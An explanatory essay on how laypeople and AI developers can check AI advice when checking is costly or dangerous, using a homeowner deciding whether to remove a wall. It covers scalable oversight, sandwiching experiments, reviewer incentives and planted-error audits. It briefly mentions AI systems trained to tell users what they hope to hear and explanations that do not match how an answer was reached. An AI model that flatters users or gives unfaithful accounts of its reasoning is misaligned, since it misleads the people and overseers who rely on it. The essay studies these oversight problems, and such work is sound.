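# How non-experts can check AI advice when checking is costly or dangerous

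## Why can a non-expert not simply check what an AI says?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about illness, law, money and building work just as fluently when they are wrong. Many of the people who ask have no training in the subject, so they have to decide whether to act on advice that they could not have produced and may not be able to judge. People have long had this problem with doctors, lawyers and mechanics. Sometimes there is a check that anyone can carry out, but often checking takes money or skill, and in some cases it can do as much damage as the mistake it should catch. The companies that train AI systems have the same problem, because they too depend on people to say which answers are good.

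A homeowner wants to open her kitchen into the dining room. She sends an AI system a description of the house and some photographs, and asks about the wall between the two rooms. The system answers that the wall carries no load and that she can remove it. She has roughly four options: believe the answer, ask another AI system, pay a structural engineer to look at the house, or start knocking the wall down and stop if something moves.

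Many people use AI as the fictional homeowner does. Henrys reports in *Half of all people have used artificial intelligence for DIY help* that half of more than 2,000 people surveyed in the UK for the insurer Aviva had used AI for guidance on home repairs or installations. Most of the jobs in the article are small, such as bleeding radiators and assembling furniture, and 70 per cent of people said they had completed the task successfully. But 13 per cent spent between £250 and £499 putting right a failed attempt.

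The homeowner is the *overseer*, the person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's advice, and here she has no specialist training in its subject. A *check* is any step that can reveal that the advice is wrong before she has fully acted on it. The engineer's survey is a check, and so is putting the question to a second AI system. If the two systems disagree, at least one answer is wrong, but agreement would prove much less.

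The *checking cost* is the money, time and expertise that a check uses. It doesn't include any harm the check does, which has to be considered separately. Her fourth option, knocking out a few bricks and watching the ceiling for cracks, takes almost no money, time or expertise. But if the wall is load-bearing, it may bring down whatever the wall was holding up. A check that can itself cause harm if the advice is wrong is called a *hazardous test*.

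If she simply believes the answer, she relies on an *opaque procedure*, meaning a way of producing answers whose steps she cannot inspect or follow. The system may well print its reasons under the verdict, but she has no means of telling good structural reasoning from bad. (An engineer's calculations would be just as opaque to her.)

The *ground truth* is the correct answer, in this case whether the wall really carries load. Compared with the ground truth, her decision can be wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* is accepting wrong advice, as when she removes a wall that was supporting the floor above. *False rejection* is rejecting correct advice, as when she keeps a wall that she could safely have removed, or pays for a steel beam that she did not need. An overseer can avoid every false rejection by believing everything, or every false acceptance by believing nothing, so judging how well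 somebody checks requires counting both errors.

### Four kinds of advice

How well an overseer can protect herself depends more on how she can check an answer than on how hard the question was to answer.

Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone who can count to nine can quickly confirm that a finished one is correct by checking that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, calls checks "bounded" if they confirm an answer without reconstructing it. A student who could never have solved a differential equation can still substitute the proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides agree. Osano also counts tests such as whether a probability lies between 0 and 1 as bounded. That test is quick and can prove an answer wrong, but passing it is hardly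 any evidence that the answer is right. An overseer who trusts a pass on it as much as a pass on the substitution check will be overconfident.

Other advice can be checked well, but the check is expensive. The homeowner's wall is an example, as long as she can afford the engineer. *Introduction to structural engineering for domestic clients* (Daraz, Malhotra and Tiemann, 2026) explains that the engineer identifies the load-bearing walls, may recommend intrusive investigations, and calculates what any new beams or columns must carry. Complicated alterations can also need extensive surveys, testing and supervision on site.

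Checking documents can be as expensive as checking buildings. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and says, yes or no, whether the company broke each law on a list. The obvious way to verify the answers is to have an expert read the same hundreds of pages.

The decisive test of a new medicine can be dangerous. Suppose an AI system proposes a compound and predicts that it is safe. Laboratory and animal tests can reduce the doubt, but eventually a person has to take the drug, and that person could be harmed if the prediction is wrong.

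Some advice can't be checked decisively before its consequences arrive. If an AI system recommends a pension reform on the grounds that it will leave the country better off in thirty years, the evidence will come long after the government has acted. Someone can redo the arithmetic or look up whether the cited precedents exist, and may catch a blunder that way, but these checks can't establish whether the policy will work.

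Whether a piece of advice is costly or dangerous to check can depend on who receives it. A structural engineer with doubts about a wall in her own house can survey it herself, which takes little more than her time. A homeowner who cannot afford an engineer effectively has no access to a survey, so the only check left to her is the dangerous one of taking a hammer to the wall.

Osano contrasts bounded checks with unbounded ones, such as deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of a growing population. In an unbounded check, there is nothing to substitute the answer into, and the checker needs about as much competence as the person who did the work, often more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". Osano adds that AI is most useful exactly where no bounded check exists. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people also use AI heavily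 for programming, where running the program is often a quick test of at least part of the answer. Still, much of the advice people want from AI has no bounded check, and the answer itself doesn't show which advice that is.

### What the layperson lacks

A layperson may be unable to check a technical design. CROSSUK, a British scheme that collects reports of safety concerns about structures, describes one such case in *Report 1236*, in which a householder was having a load-bearing wall removed. No AI was involved, but the householder's position was close to that of someone with a chatbot's answer. The householder had engineering calculations and marked-up drawings showing four steel beams, steel columns and new foundations. But the design did not show how the designer had worked out the loads, made no allowance for wind, and included no calculation of how the beams and columns would frame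 together to stop the building swaying. The builder thought the design unsatisfactory, got no reply from the designer and stopped work. A chartered engineer's review then led to a complete redesign. CROSSUK believes the builder's pause may have prevented a collapse.

The homeowner's first difficulty would have been not knowing what to look for. CROSSUK comments that people too often assume a wall is there only to take vertical loads, when it may be essential to the lateral stability of the whole building. The homeowner might sensibly go upstairs, find that nothing rests on the wall, and conclude that the AI system was right. She would have read the check correctly, but it would not have shown whether the building needs the wall to resist sideways forces.

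In medicine, the same gap affects the advice itself. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, most of them with the help of a language model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. Someone who doesn't know which symptom matters has no particular reason to report it, and may then get advice that would be right for a different illness. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but they still depend on what the patient thinks to mention.

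Even an overseer who knows what to look for may be unable to carry out the check. According to CROSSUK, very little about a building's materials, their condition, earlier alterations or the paths by which loads reach the ground can be fully learned without inspecting it. The designer in the report never visited and worked from the architect's drawings. An AI system with a few photographs is hardly better placed. Reagan Langeveld, a New Zealand builder quoted in FutureFive's *AI & TV renovation dreams putting NZ homes at risk*, says of AI design tools that "it cannot tell you what is inside your walls". He sells renovations, so he has an interest in saying this, but he is surely right. The homeowner has access to the house but lacks the skill to open up the structure safely and do the calculations afterwards, just as a patient may have read that a scan would settle the matter but have no way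 to perform one.

Finally, even if someone does the work for her, she may be *unable to judge the result*. CROSSUK warns that computer-generated calculations may look professional to a client and still be incorrect. In the medical experiment, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues infer that participants may not have been able to recognise the best suggestions. Osano cites a similar finding from mathematics, that undergraduates may judge whether a purported proof is valid by its format, symbols or air of authority.

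People are also poor judges of their own understanding, which makes this obstacle worse. Osano cites a review in which readers' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with their measured understanding. So if a homeowner reads a wrong explanation of load paths and feels that she follows it, that feeling is weak evidence that she understands it, and it may persuade her not to consult an engineer.

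The householder in the CROSSUK case escaped because a builder knew enough to be suspicious. There were also warning signs that a layperson could have found in an evening. The designer belonged to neither of the two main professional institutions, the firm was not on the register of companies, and its website listed no staff names or telephone number. Such checks cover only the adviser, but in this case they would have given good reason to doubt the design too.

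### Why the problem reaches AI oversight

Developers of AI systems also rely on human judgement in training. In one common method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training rewards whatever convinces them. A rater's false acceptance can affect more than one house, because it goes into a system that may later advise many homeowners. Expert checking may also be impractical at this stage. In the company records example, all that expert reading would yield a single training label, which Guan and colleagues call unreasonably expensive.

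In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrated the problem with health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could potentially give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so a question about an illness was likely to produce an imitation of some random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get it to give the best health advice it can, and how they could even tell whether it was doing so.

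Cotra's second question is harder to answer than whether the advice is right, which is what the homeowner wants to know. Advice can be correct and safe but still well short of the best the model could have given. To tell whether they got the model's best advice, her overseers would need some idea of what a better answer would be.

The example has since become common. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that Americans use chatbots to help make diagnoses on their own and to learn more about what a doctor has told them, and that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This finding reflects users' impressions of the advice, and a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong could find both helpful.

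*Scalable oversight* is research on how weaker judges can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Definitions differ in whether they treat people's time or their ability as scarce, and the homeowner is short of both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two of these definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human oversight, so they treated time as scarce. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, treated ability as scarce, because the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires.

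Cotra also suggested a way to study this problem experimentally, which she called *sandwiching*. Non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task but worse than experts, who hold the answers used for scoring. One of her examples was a translation model supervised by people fluent in only one of the two languages.

In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like, but without help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the model's behaviour and compare it with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. In the medical version, non-clinicians would try to make a model give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

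The rule forbids the homeowner from calling the engineer, even though she ought to, because the experiment is practice for cases where no engineer knows better than the AI. The researchers want techniques that would still work in those cases, and they keep real experts in reserve to find out when a technique has failed.

This also limits the method, because it needs experts who are clearly ahead of the model. Such experts were easy to find when the model was GPT-3 and the subject was medicine. Bean and colleagues note that language models now achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, so experts have little lead left on questions of that type. Researchers still use the design where the gap is wide enough. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who may lack the software expertise to say fully what they want or to verify what they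 get. The model drafts a requirements document for the product, and the expert takes no part until the evaluation. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

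## When is a check worth what it costs?

Whether the homeowner should call the structural engineer depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the AI system's advice is right, the gain *B* from acting on right advice, the loss *L* from acting on wrong advice, and the cost *c* of checking. If she doesn't act, she keeps the wall, which counts as zero.

If she trusts the advice and removes the wall, she gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, trusting yields

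*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

A perfect check always tells right advice from wrong. If she pays for one, she spends *c* whatever the result, removes the wall only if the advice was right, and otherwise leaves it alone. Checking yields

*pB* − *c*

Checking is therefore better than trusting when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, because she would lose more on average from errors than from checking for them. Checking is better than declining when *pB* is greater than *c*.

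Suppose the open kitchen is worth £10,000 to her after she has paid the builder, removing a load-bearing wall would cost her £100,000, and the engineer charges £600. These figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The average results for advisers of different reliability are:

| Probability that the advice is right | Trust | Check | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −£94,500 | −£100 | £0 |
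| 0.90 | −£1,000 | £8,400 | £0 |
| 0.95 | £4,500 | £8,900 | £0 |
| 0.995 | £9,450 | £9,350 | £0 |

At a probability of 0.05, the wall almost certainly has to stay, so paying an engineer to confirm it would waste her money. At 0.95, the risk of error costs her £5,000 on average, and the engineer removes that risk for £600. At 0.995, the average loss is only £500, so by this calculation she should save the fee. Between these last two cases, the check stops being worth the fee when the chance of error falls below *c*/*L*, which is 0.6 per cent here.

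An adviser who is right 99.5 per cent of the time is still wrong once in 200 answers. A homeowner with a less reliable adviser calls an engineer before removing a wall, so no load-bearing wall comes down. If the adviser is reliable enough that homeowners stop calling the engineer, one in 200 of them removes a load-bearing wall. There are then more accidents, even though each homeowner is better off on average.

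Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a related effect in a model where the checker also decides how long to look. An error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if missed. Each further minute of checking is less likely to find an error, so it is best to stop when the chance of one slipping through has fallen to about 0.85 per cent. That takes about 12 minutes if the AI errs in 10 per cent of drafts and less than one minute if it errs in 1 per cent, but just as many errors get through in both cases. The better AI therefore saves time without improving the finished work. Quality improves only once the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85 per cent, at which point the checker stops checking altogether. The exact figure depends on Lijo's assumption about how people search.

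These calculations also treat a 1 in 200 chance of losing £100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of £500. For most households it is much worse, which is why people buy insurance that costs more than the average payout. A homeowner who could not absorb the loss might sensibly pay the engineer £600 even if the advice has a 0.995 chance of being right. If the ceiling could fall on someone, £100,000 is far too low an estimate of the loss.

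### The most a check can be worth

Decision analysts call what a check is worth the *value of information*. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who developed it in 1966, and defines the value as the expected gain from the better decisions that new information makes possible. In its example, there is a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella costs $50 on average, so even a perfect forecast can't be worth more than that. If an umbrella costs $20 (an assumed price), it makes sense to buy one when there is no forecast. A perfect forecast is then worth $18, the average saving from not buying umbrellas on dry days.

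The homeowner's check works the same way. If she would otherwise trust the advice, a perfect check is worth (1 − *p*)*L* to her, because it saves her from the errors. If she would otherwise decline, it is worth *pB*, because it lets her go ahead when that is safe. A check is worth most when going ahead and declining would look equally good without it. With the assumed figures, that happens when *p* is about 0.91, and she should be willing to pay up to about £9,100. At 0.95 the most she should pay is £5,000, and at 0.995 it is £500.

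A check is therefore worth nothing if no result would change what she does. This matters more for the poor checks a layperson can do than for the engineer's survey.

### Checks that make mistakes

Let *a* be the probability that right advice passes a check, and *b* the probability that wrong advice passes it. A perfect check has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If the homeowner acts on a pass and declines on a failure, the check yields

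*paB* − (1 − *p*)*bL* − *c*

Suppose she spends an evening upstairs looking for anything that rests on the wall, and values the evening at £50. Assume that right advice passes this check 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice 70 per cent. If *p* is 0.95, checking yields £5,000 on average, £500 more than trusting the advice. The check catches only three errors in ten, but errors are so expensive that this saves her £1,500 on average. False rejections lose her an average of £950, and the evening costs £50.

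Now suppose she spends the evening reading the AI system's explanation instead, and it convinces her 95 per cent of the time whether or not the advice is right. This check yields £4,225, which is £275 less than not checking at all. She learns nothing about the wall, because wrong advice passes as often as right advice, and in one case out of 20 she drops her plan for no good reason.

Even the first lay check stops being worthwhile when the adviser improves. At *p* = 0.995, checking yields £8,555, while trusting the advice without checking yields £9,450. More than 98 per cent of failed checks would then be false alarms, so she should go ahead even after a failure, which makes the check pointless. With these pass rates, even a free check is useless once *p* exceeds about 0.97.

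People seem to engage more with a task when checking is easier or the stakes are higher, as they did in five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). Effort is also limited, so checking one answer can leave less for the next. *PA-User* (2026) models how people deal with AI-generated content by giving simulated users a limited effort budget and having them accept, verify or discard each item.

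In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people seemed to skip checks mostly because they didn't know enough about the subject, although very few participants explained why. Someone who would learn little from their own check is right to skip it. They still have to compare trusting the advice with declining it or paying an expert, and it would be a mistake to trust it merely because they can't check it.

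### Auditing only some answers

Economists have studied a related problem, where one party knows the truth and the other has to pay to find out. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes an investor and a firm whose project has an uncertain return. Only the firm sees the return unless there is an audit, which costs money and reveals it accurately. Before the project starts, they agree on how much the firm will pay and which outcomes will lead to an audit.

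If the agreed payment varied among outcomes that nobody audits, the firm would report whichever one required the smallest payment, so the payment has to be the same for all of them. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best agreement is then an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a fixed sum when the project does well and is audited only when it says it cannot pay. An investor who is owed £100 and receives it doesn't need to know whether the project earned £150 or £300, but does need to check a claim that it earned only £40. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, since nobody has to verify losses too small to claim for.

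Townsend then shows that random audits can do even better. Auditing every report of a bad result is more than enough to deter lying, so the parties can audit somewhat less often and save part of the cost without giving the firm a reason to lie. Townsend gives bank and tax audits as examples. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a similar model, in which an agency that cannot afford to audit every applicant commits in advance to audit probabilities and penalises the false reports it detects.

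Part of this applies to an AI adviser, because the homeowner cannot see whether the wall carries load and finding out costs money. Like the lender, she can check only the answers that would hurt her if they were wrong. If the AI system says the wall is load-bearing, she leaves it alone, and if that answer is wrong, she gives up the £10,000 kitchen unnecessarily. With a 5 per cent chance of error, her expected loss is £500, which is less than the engineer's fee. She need only call the engineer when the AI system says she can go ahead.

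Townsend's other assumptions hold less well. The firm in the model knows its return and has a reason to lie about it, whereas an AI system may simply be wrong, and the threat of an audit can't give it knowledge it lacks. The homeowner also can't penalise the system, so random audits would not deter wrong answers. A developer has more power, because training can penalise the wrong answers that audits uncover. Townsend also assumes that audits make no mistakes, which is roughly true of a good engineer's inspection but not of an evening the homeowner spends checking upstairs, and that both parties know how likely each outcome is.

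In Townsend's basic model the firm pays for the audit, but the homeowner has to pay for her own check. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also puts the whole cost on the party that commissions the work. In its model, a fixed cost per check doesn't change the best terms to offer, but it can make delegating the work no longer worthwhile.

### When the overseer does not know *p*

The check is worth its cost to the homeowner only if the AI's error rate is above 0.6 per cent, and she doesn't know the error rate. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, she would need about 500 answers to similar questions, all checked and all correct, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that threshold. At £600 each, the checks would cost about £300,000. A company that advises thousands of homeowners might pay this, but she has only one wall to decide about, so she must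 rely on other evidence about the system.

Her uncertainty about *p* is itself a reason to check, because wrongly trusting the advice would lose her far more money than calling the engineer unnecessarily. If she believes that *p* is 0.995 when it is really 0.95, she trusts the advice and ends up £4,400 worse off on average than if she had called the engineer. The opposite mistake loses her £100 on average. Even if she is 97 per cent sure that she has the better adviser and allows only a 3 per cent chance that she has the worse one, the average error rate is 0.635 per cent, which is high enough to justify the engineer's fee.

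Lijo's model shows the same imbalance. A user who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, and one who underestimates it tenfold loses about seven, when the AI errs often enough for checking to be worthwhile under either belief. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs rather than none. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs, so it is not evidence of how people would behave.

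A single value of *p* can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose nine houses in ten are simple and the tenth is an old house with several earlier alterations. An adviser that is always right about the simple houses and right 95 per cent of the time about the old ones is right 99.5 per cent of the time overall. That figure understates the risk for the owner of an old house, who faces an average loss of £5,000 from errors. She should check even if opening up the structure raises the cost to £3,000. If the check costs £6,000, it is no longer worth the money, and she is left with advice that is wrong one time in 20.

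There is some reason to expect AI errors to be more common where checking is expensive. Hidden alterations to a wall, for example, make it harder to judge from photographs and make the engineer's survey more expensive. Training may add to the problem, since developers are less likely to find and correct errors where checking is expensive. People may not become more careful to compensate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks, even where it was less accurate, and scrutinised its output less when they were under load or short of time.

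How well a check works can also depend on *p*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise. In the formula, *b* or *c* would increase as the adviser improved, and checking would stop being worthwhile sooner than the table suggests.

### When somebody else bears the loss

So far the homeowner has paid for all the damage from her own mistakes. Suppose instead that an insurer would cover £90,000 of the £100,000, leaving her to pay £10,000. With *p* at 0.95, trusting the advice now yields her £9,000 on average and checking it yields £8,900, so she skips the engineer. This exposes the insurer to an average loss of £4,500. Paying the £600 for the check would make her and the insurer £4,400 better off in total, but she has no reason to do so because she would be £100 worse off herself.

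Huang and colleagues study this conflict between workers and the institutions that employ them. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The institution loses more from a failure than the worker does. A worker who is poor at checking may therefore delegate when the institution would prefer manual work, even with no mistaken beliefs about the AI. A better AI system can make this worse because more workers who check poorly will delegate.

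To show how the model's numbers could come from real data, Huang and colleagues used 38 cases from one clinician in a diagnostic dataset. The clinician fully matched the expert diagnosis on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with AI, but was about a third faster with AI. A difference of two cases proves very little, but faster and less accurate work is what we would expect when one person saves time and others bear the consequences of the errors.

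One response is to make whoever makes the decision liable for the harm. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find in a theoretical model that making operators of AI systems liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. In the homeowner's case, liability for the full £100,000 would once again make it worthwhile to call the engineer. Liability would not help an operator who has no affordable way to check.

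Another response is to pay people to check, but paying for correct answers works badly when the AI is usually right. Suppose a careful check takes effort worth £1 to the reviewer and always finds any error. If the AI is wrong once in 100 answers, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being correct by one percentage point, so the firm must pay £100 per correct answer to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000, the firm must pay £1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer, under any scheme that pays reviewers only for accuracy and never fines them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, in which firms facing this problem may rationally prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

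Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5 per cent of tasks contain a planted error, a £20 bonus is enough to justify the £1 of effort that each check takes. The bonuses cost the firm an average of £1 per task, however reliable the AI becomes. The firm must already know the right answers to the tasks with planted errors, and those errors have to look like the AI's own, or reviewers could learn to spot them and stop checking everything else.

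## What can justify trusting a procedure one cannot inspect?

The homeowner must decide whether to believe an adviser whose reasoning she cannot follow and whose error rate she doesn't know. Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe an expert without having any of the expert's evidence. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, though he has evidence for neither. He could investigate any one belief like these, but not all of them, and he doubts that he could ever learn the mathematics behind relativity. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

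In Hardwig's account, the expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has them. She may know, for example, that the expert has studied the question long and systematically. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that a layperson can raise objections but must let the expert judge them, unless she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

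Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. This makes some questions much better suited to an AI system than others. If a patient asks whether laetrile cures cancer, the answer may trace back through the system's training text to researchers who ran the studies. But nobody has inspected the homeowner's wall, and the AI system has only a few photographs and a lot of text about other houses. The homeowner therefore has better reason to believe what the system says about how engineers recognise load-bearing walls than what it says about whether her wall is one.

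A non-expert also needs some reason to think the adviser is an expert at all. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records. A novice can apply all five to an AI adviser, but most are weaker evidence than they would be for a person.

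### Arguments and explanations

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if novices can too. Suppose the AI system says that a wall carries no load because the floor joists run parallel to it and no wall stands above it. The homeowner can go upstairs and look for a wall. The argument fails if she finds one, but if she doesn't, she still can't tell whether the two facts are enough to show that the wall carries no load. In the CROSSUK case, the missing consideration was sideways movement, which neither fact concerns.

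A novice can also judge experts by how they argue. An expert who rebuts every point her rival makes, while the rival rebuts none of hers, probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without being experts. Such replies are almost no evidence of expertise in a chatbot, because chatbots are always fluent.

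An AI system's explanation may also fail to describe how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does describe this. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls an image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. That classifier gave only labels, but a chatbot with the same fault could also explain its answers. Because its training text would include many descriptions of wolves, it could write convincingly, and perhaps accurately, about the animal's muzzle and eyes even though it had based its answer on the snow. The explanation is itself generated text, and training a system to write explanations that people find convincing does not ensure that they match the computation behind the answer.

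If the homeowner could check every step of an argument, it wouldn't matter whether the argument was faithful, because its validity doesn't depend on how the system found it. Faithfulness matters when she can't check the steps and instead takes the explanation as a sign that the system reasons as an engineer would. She can partly test whether the explanation is faithful by opening a new conversation and changing a detail it relied on, for example by saying that the joists rest on the wall. If the system still tells her to remove the wall, the joists were probably not the reason for its first answer. If the answer changes, she knows that the joists affect it, but irrelevant details may affect it too.

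### Agreement between advisers

The homeowner's cheapest option is to ask a second AI system. Goldman shows that a second opinion can be worth nothing even if both advisers are fairly reliable. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them. The second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if

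P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong)

A second adviser must be able to avoid at least some of the first one's mistakes, though the two needn't be completely independent. Goldman rejects the suggestion that a novice should presume independence when she knows nothing either way, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. The suggestion looks even weaker for AI systems, whose developers train them on much of the same text.

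How much a second system's agreement should reassure the homeowner depends heavily on how many errors the two systems share. Suppose each is right about walls 95 per cent of the time, and both tell her she can go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.28 per cent, which is below the 0.6 per cent at which she should stop paying for an engineer. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is 2.6 per cent, and she should call the engineer. She should do so whenever the second system repeats more than about 11 per cent of the first one's errors, but she has no way to measure that percentage.

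*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested how well a second model can reveal the errors of a first. It compared three methods. In one, the second model answers the question afresh and a program compares the two answers. In another, a program measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the words of the first answer, which the paper calls the model's surprise. In the third, the researchers ask the second model whether the first answer is correct. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They are averages over pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

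| Task | Fresh answer | Surprise | "Is this correct?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Trivia with a supporting text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Trivia without a supporting text | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Most people would probably check a chatbot's answer by pasting it into another chatbot and asking whether it is correct, but this was the worst method on every task. The homeowner would do better to ask the second chatbot her original question without showing it the first answer.

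Comparing fresh answers worked best on the mathematical problems, probably because there are so many possible wrong numbers that two models rarely give the same one by chance. The homeowner's question has only one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. She could instead ask each system which of the six ground-floor walls carry load. That question has 64 possible answers, so two systems would be unlikely to give the same wrong one for unrelated reasons, though they could still do so because they share a misconception.

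Shared weaknesses made the surprise measure fail in one case. With two models of nearly equal accuracy on trivia, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty was still a good guide, scoring 0.85. Whether a stronger second model helps seems to depend on the task. On exam questions, the gap in accuracy made no clear difference, and the highest scores came from pairs of models of the same size from different developers. On trivia, larger gaps went with better detection.

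These results come from small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. They are poor evidence about today's best chatbots. If developers have removed most of the careless mistakes from those systems, the remaining errors may come largely from gaps and misconceptions in the training text they share. Agreement between two systems would then be weaker evidence that an answer is correct than their accuracy suggests.

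### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts give them to people who have mastered what the experts consider fundamental. Language models' medical exam scores are weaker credentials than they look, because an exam tests only a sample of what a practitioner needs to know, and what a pass implies about the rest depends on who took it. A person who passes an engineering exam has usually also had years of supervised practice, and would know that a photograph can't show what is behind the plaster. An exam mark alone doesn't justify assuming the same of an AI system.

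A layperson can more easily find out about an adviser's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns nothing from the wall, which gives it an advantage over a builder who wants the job. But a company that sells steel beams might run the chatbot, so the homeowner should find out who does. She is less likely to notice a bias that came from training, such as a tendency to tell users what they hope to hear. Comparing systems won't help her discover such a bias if their developers trained them in the same way. Goldman makes the same point about a bias that affects a whole profession, since the colleagues who confirm an expert's opinion share it.

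### Track records

Goldman thinks that a track record may be the novice's best evidence, although using one seems to require her to assess answers she can't judge. He points out that some claims only experts can check at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether it runs after the repair. An adviser who is repeatedly right in this way must know something, even if the novice never learns what it is.

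Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which take too many steps for any person to follow. Under their theory, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an analogy from Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes another good one likely tomorrow, provided the machine is still there. AI developers often replace the model behind a chatbot, and the old model's track record is much weaker evidence about the new one.

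Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking the simulation reliable, and they name four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements. There are no equations for good advice about walls, so for an AI adviser only validation is of much use.
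- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether models with different structures give the same result. Changing a few settings of one model isn't enough, for much the same reason that Goldman gives no credit to the guru's followers.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use.*
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

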